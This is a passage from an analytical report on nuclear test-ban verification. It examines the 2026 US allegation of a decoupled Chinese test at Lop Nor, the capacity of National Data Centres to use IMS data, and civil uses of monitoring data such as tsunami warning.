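DiNanno made the accusation at the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026, a day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired. He said China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, had hidden them by decoupling, and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He dated one past test to 22 June 2020. His speech, reprinted in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), gives no time, yield or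 supporting data for that test. The State Department had said in 2019 that China probably carried out several weapon-related "tests or experiments" in 2018, but according to Liang it had never before directly accused China of breaking the test-ban treaty.

In a CTBTO (2026) statement the same day, Floyd said the IMS had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this finding. He was responding to reports of tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. DiNanno had used that figure only for the tests he said China was preparing, so the statement didn't quite address his claim about June 2020.

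Floyd had also said that the network's stated capability starts at about 500 tonnes, so his statement did not exclude a smaller test. It therefore did not show that the accusation was groundless, although China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said on 11 February that it fully demonstrated this, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

### The signal at Makanchi

Yeaw gave the details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. He said that IMS station PS23, at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 GMT from the Lop Nor test site, about 720 km away. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but "a singular explosion". He said the data fitted neither a mining blast nor an earthquake.

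In a second statement that day, the CTBTO said the IMS had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 9:18, and gave approximate coordinates for both. The events were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said these data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence.

Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the CTBTO mentioned the two events only in its second statement, and suggests that American officials may have been in contact with its staff. Another possible reason is that Yeaw had by then given the time, so analysts knew which minute of the recordings to examine. The first statement said the IMS could detect explosions of 500 tonnes or more. The second said it could identify them, which is more accurate because the network had evidently detected much smaller events without being able to identify them.

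The events were too weak to be included in the IDC's bulletin, which requires detections at three primary stations. According to Osugi, NORSAR found that only the station in Kazakhstan had detected them. Signatories could have looked at the recordings at any time since 2020, but nothing in the bulletin prompted them to.

On 23 February Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament that the event was "a probable explosion", which was more cautious than his wording six days earlier. The news site Space War reported that he put its yield at 10 tonnes if it was nuclear, or 5 tonnes of conventional explosive.

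China continued to deny the accusation and called it a pretext for new American tests. When a reporter asked about the CTBTO's two events, spokeswoman Mao Ning called the accusation "unsubstantiated and entirely groundless" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026). Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note in *Nuclear Testing* (2026) that China did not comment on the seismic events themselves. China's silence on them is not evidence of a test, though an explanation, such as the record of a local blast, could have weakened the American case.

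### How large was it?

The formula for Lop Nor gives:

2.75 = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(Y)

The logarithm is therefore −2.27, and Y is 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tonnes. With B set at 1, as the National Research Council recommends for very small events, the result is 20 tonnes.

Both figures assume that the explosion was in close contact with the rock. If it had been decoupled in a large cavity in hard rock, they would have to be multiplied by 20 to 40. For long, tunnel-like cavities, Kitov gives a factor of only about 5 to 10, based on chemical explosions.

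| Estimate | In contact with the rock | In a tunnel-like cavity | In a large cavity in hard rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with B = 0.75 | 5 tonnes | 27–54 tonnes | 110–220 tonnes |
| United States | 10 tonnes | 50–100 tonnes | 200–400 tonnes |
| Formula with B = 1 | 20 tonnes | 100–200 tonnes | 400–800 tonnes |
| NORSAR | 3–15 tonnes | 15–150 tonnes | 60–600 tonnes |

These figures are estimates, not measurements. Seismologists fitted the formula mainly to tests above a kiloton, which at Lop Nor means magnitudes above 4.45, and this event was 1.7 units below that. The formula also needs a body-wave magnitude, but SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from a German research institute, says the 2.75 was on the Richter scale, which is a different measure.

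The last two columns also apply only if there was a cavity, which the signal doesn't show. Kitov estimates that hiding about 1 kiloton requires a cavity with a radius of roughly 20 metres. The volume needed is roughly proportional to the yield, so 200 to 400 tonnes would require a radius of 12 to 15 metres. China would have had to remove some 7,000 to 13,000 cubic metres of rock, perhaps years before the test.

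In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez think the site suits decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. But Liang says China's known tests there were in granite and other rock, so the hard-rock factors seem more appropriate.

### Two events 59 km apart

The CTBTO placed one event near 40.65°N, 89.22°E and the other near 41.08°N, 89.63°E, about 59 km to the northeast. Osugi puts both more than 100 km from the test site.

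Locations from a single station are rough. At a distance of 720 km, an error of one degree in the measured direction moves the location by about 13 km, and an error of one second in the delay between the P-waves and S-waves moves it by about 12 km. A difference of less than five degrees between the two measured directions could therefore put two signals from the same place 59 km apart. Such a difference would not be surprising with signals this weak, though the CTBTO's statement gave no margins of error.

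Two unrelated events are also unlikely to have happened within 12 seconds of each other. Kitov's search of an area of about 750 by 780 km found 12 events on 22 June. At that rate, the chance that another event would follow a given one within 12 seconds is about 1 in 600. Even if the search missed ten times as many events because they were too weak, the chance would be less than 2 per cent. The two events were therefore probably connected, and the distance between them is more likely to be due to location error than to separate sources.

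A connection between the two events doesn't show what caused them. A small earthquake can follow another within seconds, and miners can fire two charges. If the sources really were 59 km apart, the second event can't have been a cavity collapse or any other direct effect of an explosion at the first site.

### Explosion or earthquake?

NORSAR examined the signal and published its findings on 19 February. The P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, which can indicate an explosion. But NORSAR said natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially in recordings from a single station, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

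Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, told NPR that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He thought a natural event was still possible. If it was a nuclear test, he estimated a yield of perhaps tens of tons without decoupling, or hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with decoupling.

Earthquakes happen near the test site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) studied one, including how to tell it from an explosion, in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*. For an event of magnitude 2.75, well below the IDC's limit for screening, analysts have little evidence besides the ratio of P-waves to S-waves.

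NORSAR's judgement is the most convincing of those made public. It explains why the US government might suspect an explosion and why one station's recording isn't enough to prove it.

### Kitov's search and the satellite images

Kitov had only the event's date, from news reports, and could not tell which time zone it referred to, so he searched three days of IMS data, from 21 to 23 June. He used cross-correlation with 76 earlier events as templates and found 30 events. Twenty were between 6:00 and 15:00, which he took as a sign that most were mining or other industrial activity.

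He published the number of events per day but did not say whether any of them was at 9:18. His templates may also have come from too far away to match an event at the test site, because he chose them from a grid with points 1.5 degrees apart (about 170 km from north to south). He took them from the IDC's bulletin, and the events he describes there date from 2003 onwards, after China's last declared test. The search could therefore easily have missed a small explosion at the test site.

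The bulletin listed one event in Kitov's area that day, at 10:38 GMT, with a magnitude of 3.87. Rodgers and Bermudez report that the US Geological Survey recorded a magnitude 4.1 earthquake at 6:38 pm local time, about 200 km from the test site. In Beijing time, 6:38 pm is 10:38 GMT, so this is almost certainly the same event. It happened 80 minutes after the alleged test and was much stronger, so it didn't produce the signal Yeaw described.

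Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, also compared satellite images of Lop Nor's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant changes, including at Tunnel 5, where analysts have noted a lot of activity since 2020. But they concluded that the images neither support nor disprove the accusation. China could have used another part of the site, or tested in Tunnel 5 without leaving visible signs. It could also have dug a cavity before March.

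### The theory of a collapsed cavity

SWP's analysis, published in August 2026, argues more strongly for a nuclear test, though it too calls the evidence inconclusive. It interprets the second signal as the collapse of a cavity after a decoupled explosion. A collapse would explain the 12-second gap and why Yeaw spoke of a single explosion.

However, SWP places the event beneath the test site without discussing the CTBTO's coordinates, which put the two signals in different places, both outside the site. Location errors could explain the mismatch, but the coordinates still wouldn't support SWP's theory. Decoupling works best when the cavity's walls withstand the explosion. If the cavity collapsed within seconds, it may have muffled the explosion less than SWP assumes.

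SWP also argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted chemical experiments are smaller. This reasoning is circular because SWP gets that yield by assuming that China decoupled the explosion, which is part of what it is trying to show. Without that assumption, the American estimate corresponds to only 5 tonnes of conventional explosive.

### Which claims could others check?

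Because PS23 belongs to the IMS, other signatories did not have to take Washington's word that there was a signal. NORSAR published its own reading two days after Yeaw gave the time. The rest of the accusation was harder to check:

| American claim | What others could check |
|---|---|
| PS23 recorded a signal at 9:18 GMT | The CTBTO and NORSAR both found it |
| It came from the Lop Nor test site | The data point to the region, but not to an exact place |
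| It was an explosion | The waves are consistent with one, but also with an earthquake |
| The explosion was nuclear | Nobody has published radionuclide evidence |
| China used decoupling to hide it | The United States has published no evidence of a cavity |
| China is preparing larger tests | Satellite images show construction, but not its purpose |

The United States may have better evidence. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether it had intelligence beyond the seismic data, but he told the Conference on Disarmament that he believed "more will be coming". In March the Washington Post reported that American intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests in recent years, according to UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*. Other governments can't examine the evidence for that claim in public either. In August SWP was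 still calling for more information from Washington, though it accepted there were good reasons to protect intelligence sources.

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the accusation against China. The results could give seismologists a better idea of how much a tunnel weakens the signal, but they can't show whether China used one in 2020.

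### The treaty tools that were missing

If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have demanded an explanation from China or asked for an on-site inspection. Neither would necessarily have settled the matter, because China could have repeated its denial and the Executive Council could have refused the inspection.

The inspectors would also have had to choose where to search. An inspection area can be no more than 50 km across in any direction. The CTBTO's two locations are too far apart to fit in one area, and the test site is further away still. By the time the United States made its accusation, more than five and a half years after the event, any radioactive xenon would have decayed.

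Osugi suggests that China could also have prevented suspicion by announcing large chemical explosions in advance, one of the treaty's voluntary confidence-building measures. That measure covers blasts of 300 tonnes or more, so it would not have applied to a 5-tonne blast.

Seismic stations closer to Lop Nor would have helped more, since they could have narrowed down the location and recorded the waves more clearly. The Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports Yeaw as saying that China had refused to allow stations at distances comparable to those the United States allows near its Nevada test site. States could agree on such stations, or on visits to one another's test sites, before the treaty enters into force. SWP reports that the Biden administration invited observers from the other four declared nuclear powers to Nevada, but China and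 Russia declined.

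## National Data Centres and unequal capacity

Every member state has the same right to IMS data, but some cannot use it. In August 2025, 34 of the 187 member states did not yet have access to the data, according to the CTBTO. Others had access but made little use of it.

### What a government has to set up

CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal* explains that users can log in only after their government nominates them on an official form, through its diplomatic mission or another official contact. Around 2013, when the CTBTO last described the limits, a state could name up to 28 users at six institutions.

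Next, the state needs an NDC. This is usually an existing institution, such as a national earthquake institute or a radiation monitoring agency, and in some countries several institutions share the work, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. Jamaica's NDC, for example, is the Earthquake Unit at the University of the West Indies. Using an existing institution saves money, but its staff may be unable to interpret some types of monitoring data. An earthquake institute may have nobody who can interpret a gamma-ray spectrum.

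Chaari (2025), in *Enhancing the Role of National Data Centres in CTBT Verification*, describes how a centre develops after that. Chaari, a CTBTO training officer, divides the process into four phases:

| Phase | What the centre does |
|---|---|
| Establishment | Opens an account and receives its official designation |
| Operation | Receives, processes, analyses and stores data |
| Institutionalisation | Makes verification and research part of the work of national institutions |
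| Leadership | Develops good practice and takes part in exercises and simulations |

Progress depends on money, equipment and staff who stay. A small centre can lose most of its ability when one trained analyst changes jobs.

The centre's main job is to give the government technical advice. Its analysts have to explain what the data show about a suspicious event, and how certain they are, in terms a minister can act on. Once the treaty is in force, they may have only a few days to do this if another state requests an inspection.

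### From reading bulletins to independent analysis

The easiest way to use the system is to read the IDC's bulletins. A single official with an account can see when and where an event happened, how large it was and whether the IDC screened it out. Somalia and Latvia, which set up their centres in 2025, could begin this way while their staff train. A government that only reads the bulletins can't check whether the IDC was right or look for events missing from them.

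A better-equipped centre can analyse the recordings itself. CTBTO (2025) reports that the European Union paid for computer equipment in eight countries, including Jamaica, Bangladesh and South Africa, so that their centres could receive data from both the IMS and local stations. The local recordings help most with small events.

Belgium shows how much work this level can involve. The Belgian National Data Centre's *Summary of activities in 2023* says its staff concentrate on radioactivity. That year they reviewed 463 spectra from particle samples, nearly nine a week, to see whether the detections the IDC had flagged mattered for the treaty. Most did not, and none of the rest clearly indicated a nuclear explosion. The staff also singled out six xenon samples with unusual amounts or ratios of isotopes and concluded that the gas most likely came from civil sources.

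They investigated three other cases in more detail: iodine-131 on the remote island of St Helena, cerium-144 at several IMS stations, and man-made isotopes that national networks in northern Europe had detected. The last case shows why a centre may want data from outside the IMS as well.

The United States has far more resources, including its own satellites and intelligence agencies. Its NDC is developing analysis software that the IDC has adopted as the basis for its new system. Norway's NDC, NORSAR, gave the IDC an improved display for threshold monitoring, which estimates the largest event the network could have missed. The French NDC helps develop the IDC's infrasound software.

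These contributions give poorer states better tools than they could build themselves, but they also leave much of the design to the most capable centres. Experts from 25 NDCs did test the American software for the IDC's analysts and send comments, which suggests that at least a couple of dozen centres have staff who can judge such a tool.

### How many states use the data

The CTBTO publishes the number of authorised users but not much about what they do:

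| Question | Latest published answer |
|---|---|
| How many states have authorised users? | 153 of 187, in August 2025 |
| How many authorised users are there? | About 2,000 |
| How many states have an NDC? | No current total |
| How many states use the data regularly? | No current total |
| How much does the IDC distribute? | About 14 terabytes a year |
| Which states download the most? | No published ranking |

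*Increase in volume of data and products retrieved by National Data Centres* (Phiri, 2015) reported that 134 states had accounts in December 2014 and that each had set up at least one NDC. If every state with an account still has at least one, about 153 states have an NDC now. Roughly 130 centres used the data between 2005 and 2014, most of them fairly routinely, but some centres had never used them.

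Access has grown slowly. The number of users has risen by about a third in 12 years, from just over 1,500 in about 130 countries around 2013.

Download volumes are harder to interpret. The CTBTO says that users of SeedLink, a service for streaming seismic data, downloaded an average of 600 gigabytes a month in 2024 and 1.8 terabytes a month by the end of 2025. The increase could have come from many new users or from a few experienced centres that began copying data from more stations.

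Demand for data also depends on events. Phiri found that the volume of data sent to NDCs peaked in 2012, and linked this to the Fukushima nuclear accident and the expectation of a third North Korean test. A centre that downloads little data in a quiet year may still be able to respond in a crisis.

### Free software, computers and courses

The CTBTO gives NDCs a free software package called NDC-in-a-Box. One version handles seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data. It includes SeisComP, a program for processing seismic data, and Geotool, which analysts use to review events by hand. Another version handles radionuclide data and contains the same program that the IDC's analysts use to examine a sample's spectrum. Users can also add data from their own stations and other networks.

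Software is of little use without a suitable computer and a reliable connection. In 2025 the CTBTO installed ten donated computer systems in Djibouti, Eswatini, The Gambia, Jamaica, Lebanon, Mexico, the Solomon Islands, South Africa, Tunisia and Yemen. It also connected the NDC in the Comoros to its communications network.

Training is the larger effort, and more than 12,700 NDC staff and station operators have taken part since 1999. In 2025 the CTBTO held 24 events for about 560 people, but only six were courses on running an NDC. The others were eight events for station operators, six technical meetings and four workshops, including one in French in Tunisia and one in Spanish in Peru.

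A separate programme brought 16 experts from countries such as Ghana, Iran and Ukraine to the member states' working group on verification. Attending may matter as much as taking a course, because the group influences how the IDC processes and screens events, and a state that never sends an expert has little say in those choices.

Since 2022 the CTBTO has grouped much of this help under its National Data Centres for All initiative. CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* says the donated computers go mainly to the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. By the end of 2025, 13 states had opened or reactivated an account, 19 had received computer systems, and 17 had set up or revived an NDC, including the new centres in Somalia and Latvia.

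At that pace, giving the other 34 states access would take roughly another decade. Some of the progress also comes from states reviving NDCs that they had let lapse.

Nobody has yet published good evidence of what the initiative has achieved beyond these totals. The CTBTO says it is studying how the new centres use IMS data and interviewing their staff. The results will be better evidence than the number of installations, because a centre can own a computer and send people on courses without ever analysing a suspicious event.

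### A false accusation against Bezores

Suspected nuclear tests are rare, so NDCs practise on invented ones. Eight signatory states started the NDC Preparedness Exercises, according to *The National Data Center Preparedness Exercise 2009* (Gestermann, Bönnemann and colleagues, 2010). The first exercise took place in 2007. The organisers usually combine a real seismic event with simulated radionuclide measurements.

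In the 2019 exercise, the fictional state of Raetia tested a nuclear bomb and deliberately released radioactive particles from a reactor. It reported a reactor accident, hoping other states would overlook the xenon from its bomb.

The 2024 exercise reversed the roles by having the accusing state do the cheating. Ross, Steinberg and colleagues describe the German NDC's design in *The challenging multi-technology scenario of the NPE 2024*. A fictional state, Andlantis, asked other NDCs to help it interpret a seismic event in neighbouring Bezores. Andlantis never openly claimed that Bezores had tested a bomb, but it released evidence suggesting so.

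The event was a real earthquake near Terceira, an island in the Azores, on 14 January 2024. Mitterbauer and Ulziisaikhan, in *Mentoring on NDC Preparedness Exercise*, list the evidence that participants received between February and May:

| Evidence | What it seemed to show | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic data from Andlantis | A shallow explosion | Andlantis had falsified the data |
| Infrasound from two mobile arrays | A signal like the one from North Korea's 2013 test | Andlantis had invented it |
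| Xenon-133 at IMS stations in Germany and Sweden | A possible leak from Bezores | The gas probably came from a medical isotope plant in Belgium |
| Underwater sound at IMS station HA10, 5,500 km away | A link to the suspicious event | The signal was real and came from the earthquake |
| Xenon-131m and xenon-133 measured by Andlantis | A delayed leak from a nuclear explosion | Andlantis had invented the measurements |

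The falsified seismic data were convincing. When analysts calculated the forces at the source, they got the pattern of an explosion. Andlantis also put the event at a depth of 1 km, shallow enough for a bomb, whereas a real earthquake catalogue gave 10 km.

Andlantis refused to say where its infrasound arrays were, citing security. Participants then received "leaked" satellite pictures and had to work out the arrays' coordinates by matching the shape of an island to a map. With the coordinates, they could analyse the recordings in NDC-in-a-Box.

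The underwater signal helped expose the deception. It came from a real event in the IDC's bulletin, and its arrival time showed that the clock on Andlantis's recordings was two hours off. Participants could then compare the accuser's data with genuine IMS recordings of the same event, which looked like those of an ordinary earthquake.

The xenon was harder to judge. Wind models showed that the gas in Germany could have come from Bezores, although the Belgian plant was a better match. The invented measurements had an isotope ratio consistent with a nuclear explosion, and the winds were consistent with a leak from the site in early March, about seven weeks after the event. Xenon from North Korea's 2013 test was also detected about seven weeks after the explosion, so an analyst who knew that case might have found the false evidence more persuasive.

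Ross and colleagues explain the solution to the exercise but do not report how many centres took part or how many solved it. Those figures would be a better measure of what NDCs can do than the number of users or courses. Mitterbauer and Ulziisaikhan used the exercise for mentoring that covered how to work out an event's time and location.

It also tested whether analysts could tell when a government's signed IMS data disagree with unsigned measurements that the same government offers other states. Those states need analysts with this skill in a real dispute.

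### Does unequal skill leave the judgement to a few powers?

When a powerful state accuses another of a nuclear test, a government without analysts can't check the claim. It can believe the accusation, believe the denial or ask a friendly government. Each government formally makes its own judgement, but in practice many may repeat another government's. Training helps, but a week-long course can't replace years of experience with real data.

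The IDC's bulletins and expert help give every state with an account a common minimum of support, whatever its own capacity. This is probably enough after a large test, but it is much less useful for small events, which governments are most likely to disagree about. For example, the bulletin did not list the signal behind the American accusation against China.

States can also pool their analysts. Belgium does its own radionuclide work but cooperates with the Netherlands and Luxembourg on seismic, infrasound and hydroacoustic data, so each country doesn't need a full team for every technology. Pooling is easier for close allies than for neighbours that distrust each other, and a shared centre creates a problem if one of its members comes under suspicion.

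Independent institutes can also check some claims. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) comes from a project by VERTIC, a London research centre, to strengthen test-ban monitoring by having non-governmental analysts examine satellite images. Such images can show new tunnels or buildings but, as at Lop Nor, cannot show what they are for. The British Foreign Office paid for the work, so governments that distrust Britain may not accept VERTIC as independent.

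Few outside researchers have access to the CTBTO's own data. At the end of 2025, 60 people in 13 countries were using them under active research contracts. The most useful public check on the American claim was an analysis of the 2020 signal by NORSAR, which is itself Norway's NDC.

Norway and Belgium also show that a country can have good analysts without being a great power. It needs institutions that keep specialists employed between crises, which is easier where the same people also monitor earthquakes or radiation. The criticism is therefore too broad if it means that only the nuclear powers can judge the evidence, but it does apply to the many states that have no experienced analysts.

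The weakness of some National Data Centres would matter most in the Executive Council, where a member that abstained for lack of advice would in effect be voting against an inspection. A government that had relied on other states' analysts would have four days to decide whether to trust their conclusions.

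## Tsunami warnings and other civil uses

Nuclear tests are rare, and many agencies that serve as National Data Centres spend most of their time on earthquakes or radiation safety. IMS data can help with that work too. The main civil use of the data is tsunami warning, which member states allowed only after the 2004 Indian Ocean disaster.

### Data without a warning

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Indonesia caused a tsunami that killed about 227,000 people in 14 countries. According to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning*, 78 IMS stations detected the earthquake, and the CTBTO sent the data in near-real time to subscribing member states, including Indonesia and Thailand. India did not receive the data because it had not signed the treaty.

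Two of the worst-hit countries received the data, but the Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system that could use them. The CTBTO's own processing would also have been too slow to help people on the nearest coasts, because even its first automatic list of events takes about an hour.

Scientists and relief organisations had been asking for IMS data for years, with little success. In 2002 the member states agreed to give only old seismic data to the International Seismological Centre in Britain. The tsunami changed their minds within ten weeks. On 4 March 2005 they authorised a trial in which the CTBTO would send live data to warning centres recognised by UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency. Centres in Australia, Hawaii, Japan and Malaysia took part.

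### Why some states objected

Some governments worried about confidentiality. The treaty requires the CTBTO to make its data available to all parties, and these governments took this to mean that nobody else could have the data. The United States and others replied that the treaty doesn't forbid giving data to other organisations. China and Israel, which had usually been cautious about confidentiality, did not oppose the tsunami plan.

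Another worry was that the CTBTO would turn into a disaster-warning agency before the treaty was even in force. The decision, which CTBTO (2005) published in full, therefore states that the tsunami work "must not divert or change" the task of building and testing the verification system. Some members also disliked the idea of a continuous service because the network was officially still being tested.

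Brazil and Argentina objected for a different reason, fearing that a continuous supply of data would give the United States the benefits of the treaty without ratifying it. Most other members were unconvinced, and a Western diplomat told the Arms Control Association that this was "the wrong issue to play politics with". The Senate had rejected the treaty more than five years before the trial, and the United States was already receiving IMS data as a signatory, so the fact that it still hasn't ratified doesn't prove Brazil and Argentina right.

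Cost was a smaller problem. A confidential CTBTO paper estimated that sending raw data from some stations would cost at least $250,000 a year, about 0.25% of the 2005 budget. The estimate did not include the cost of extra staff and hardware.

### The terms of the agreement

The member states made the arrangement permanent in November 2006. CTBTO's *Standard Agreement on the Provision of Data for Tsunami Warning Purposes* (2007) contains a safeguard for nearly every concern they had raised:

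| Concern | What the agreement and its rules provide |
|---|---|
| Others might misuse the data | A centre may use them only for tsunami warning and may not pass them on |
| The data might reveal secrets | The centre must keep them confidential, even after the agreement ends |
| The CTBTO's mandate might widen | Verification always comes first |
| The service might cost too much | Neither side pays the other, and the CTBTO sends data only if its verification budget allows |
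| The wrong organisation might receive data | UNESCO must approve the centre |
| Auxiliary stations belong to their hosts | Each host must consent, either in advance or case by case |

Civil users therefore get the data free, and the CTBTO's members cover the cost of providing it. Researchers also get data free, under separate contracts.

The agreement gives the warning centres their legal right to the data. It ends when the test-ban treaty enters into force, unless the first conference of the treaty's parties decides to continue it.

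Japan signed the first agreement in August 2008. Roblin and Kalinowski (2015), in *Transmission of Raw Waveform Data*, counted 15 warning centres in 14 countries by the end of 2014. The CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning* now lists 23 centres in 22 countries. Peru joined most recently, in December 2025. The CTBTO says the data come from 164 seismic and hydroacoustic stations, up from about 100 seismic stations in 2015. If all 164 supply the warning centres, more than 100 must be auxiliary stations, so most hosts of auxiliary stations have evidently consented.

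### How much time do the data save?

A tsunami centre has to estimate an earthquake's location, depth and size before it can issue a first warning. It can start sooner if it has a station close to the source. P-waves travel at roughly 8 km a second near the source, so a station 1,000 km closer detects them about two minutes earlier. IMS data should therefore save the most time where other stations are sparse, and little or none in a country such as Japan, which has its own dense network.

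The IDC automatically forwards raw recordings, rather than its lists of events, to the warning centres. In 2015 the CTBTO put the average delay between a station and a warning centre at 30 seconds.

In *New tsunami arrangements*, the CTBTO's account of the Philippine and Australian signings, Tibor Tóth, then the CTBTO's Executive Secretary, said IMS data added two to two and a half minutes of warning time. The CTBTO now says "up to three minutes". The estimates are plausible, but the CTBTO does not explain how it arrived at them. A proper measurement would compare how soon a centre could have located past earthquakes with and without IMS data. Officials in UNESCO's tsunami programme have praised the data for their speed and accuracy, but without giving figures.

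Even two minutes could be valuable on a coast close to the earthquake, where the first wave may arrive within half an hour, but they matter much less in a country that the wave takes several hours to reach.

Tóth also said the CTBTO's dedicated communications worked close to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for other international arrangements. That looks optimistic for the CTBTO, whose network achieved 96.6 per cent in 2025, but even this is well above 82 per cent. The link from Vienna to the warning centre may be less reliable, because the CTBTO recommends an encrypted internet connection for it. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) warns that internet data aren't always available. As a safeguard, it also gets earthquake measurements from its seismic array at Matsushiro, where there is an IMS station.

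Under the agreement, however, the CTBTO supplies the data "as is" and takes no responsibility for their reliability or timeliness. This is normal legal caution, but it means a warning centre can't safely depend on IMS data alone.

### The Kamchatka earthquake of July 2025

The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula on 29 July 2025 was a good test. Russia, the United States and the Philippines all have tsunami agreements with the CTBTO, and warning centres in all three responded quickly:

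| Time (GMT) | Minutes after the earthquake | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23:24 | 0 | The earthquake begins |
| 23:30 | 6 | The Kamchatka centre declares a tsunami warning, using a magnitude of 7.0 |
| 23:34 | 10 | The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii issues its first message, using a magnitude of 8.0 |
| 23:42 | 18 | The Philippine centre reports no threat to its own coasts, using a magnitude of 8.0 |
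| 00:02 | 38 | The first tsunami waves reach a Russian sea-level gauge |

The Russian times come from *Tsunami 30.07.2025 Kamchatka* (2025), which also reports that messages had reached everyone on the local notification list by 23:38, 24 minutes before the first recorded waves.

How much the IMS contributed is unknown. The centres probably had its data, but neither the Russian timeline nor OceanExpert's *PTWS Post-event Brief* (2025), which describes the Hawaiian response, mentions that data. PHIVOLCS's *Tsunami Information No. 1* (2025), the Philippine bulletin, gives the same magnitude and depth as Hawaii, so PHIVOLCS may have adopted Hawaii's figures. At the CTBTO's own science conference six weeks later, Chebrov's *Keynote on the 30 July 2025 Kamchatka Earthquake* (2025) presented results from Russia's regional network.

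The centres' main difficulty was judging the size of the earthquake. A magnitude 8.8 earthquake releases about 16 times as much energy as a magnitude 8.0. Hawaii's first message covered only coasts within 300 km of the epicentre. Faster delivery of seismic data wouldn't have solved this, because the fault in such a large earthquake can keep slipping for several minutes, and the earthquake's full size shows up only in the slowest waves.

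Underwater sound might help here. Necmioglu, Aliaga and colleagues note in *The 15th anniversary of the “Tsunami Agreement” between UNESCO and CTBTO* that hydroacoustic data can show how much of a fault has broken. But sound takes about 11 minutes to travel 1,000 km through water, so these data would mainly help more distant coasts. The CTBTO's *Seismic shift* says researchers are still exploring the method.

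### Fukushima, 2011

The 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan also caused the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. The IMS station at Takasaki detected radioactive material from the plant on 12 March, the day after the earthquake. Stations in eastern Russia detected it on 14 March, and stations on the west coast of the United States detected it on 16 March. After about two weeks, traces had spread across the northern hemisphere, and by mid-April they had reached stations south of the equator.

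These measurements were too slow to warn people near the plant, because a particle station may need three days to produce a result. They were more useful to distant governments, which could tell their citizens what had arrived and that the amounts were tiny. They also let scientists check their models of how wind carries radioactive material.

The CTBTO normally shares its radionuclide data only with member states, but in response to the accident it began sharing them with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Health Organization about a week after the earthquake. It now belongs to the international committee that coordinates responses to radiation emergencies, according to the CTBTO's *Views of the Provisional Technical Secretariat*.

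### The Chelyabinsk meteor, 2013

On 15 February 2013, three days after North Korea's third nuclear test, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass. Twenty IMS infrasound stations recorded it. Some of the sound waves travelled twice around the Earth, which the network had never clearly observed before. Scientists used the waves to estimate the explosion's energy at about 460 kilotons of TNT, roughly 30 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

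Infrasound can't warn of a meteor, because the sound starts when the meteor is already breaking up. Detecting meteors has mostly helped the IMS itself, because nobody has exploded a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere since 1980 and large meteors are among the few events that can show how well the infrasound network would detect such an explosion.

### The submarine San Juan, 2017

The Argentine submarine ARA San Juan disappeared in the South Atlantic on 15 November 2017 with 44 people on board. IMS hydrophones near Ascension Island and the Crozet Islands, thousands of kilometres away, recorded a short, sharp sound about three hours after the submarine's last contact. A week later, the CTBTO gave Argentina the sound's time and estimated position. The Argentine navy then set off an explosive charge in the search area, and analysts used recordings of the explosion to check their method.

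A private search company found the wreck a year later, about 900 metres deep and roughly 20 km from the CTBTO's first estimate. That error is small for signals from such distant stations, but the seabed there is rugged, and the search still took a long time.

The case also shows why some states worry about secrecy. Argentina wanted help, but another navy might not want an international organisation to locate its lost submarine. The hydrophones record such an accident whether or not the country asks for help.

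### The Hunga Tonga eruption, 2022

The eruption of the Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai volcano on 15 January 2022 produced the strongest signal the infrasound network had ever recorded. All 53 infrasound stations certified at the time detected it, and the pressure wave circled the Earth several times.

The eruption caused a tsunami that ordinary warning methods were poorly suited to predict. These methods start from an earthquake's size, and the eruption's seismic signal had a magnitude of only about 5.8. Two people drowned in Peru, more than 10,000 km away, where the authorities had not issued a warning.

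Necmioglu and colleagues, who work for UNESCO, say the eruption showed the value of infrasound data, which could help warning centres judge whether a restless volcano might cause a tsunami. The CTBTO's standard agreement of 2007 covers only seismic and hydroacoustic data. But UNESCO's own agreement with the CTBTO, signed in 2010, refers to all IMS waveform data, so the UNESCO scientists argue that suitable national agencies should get infrasound data too.

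### Whales, temperature and volcanic ash

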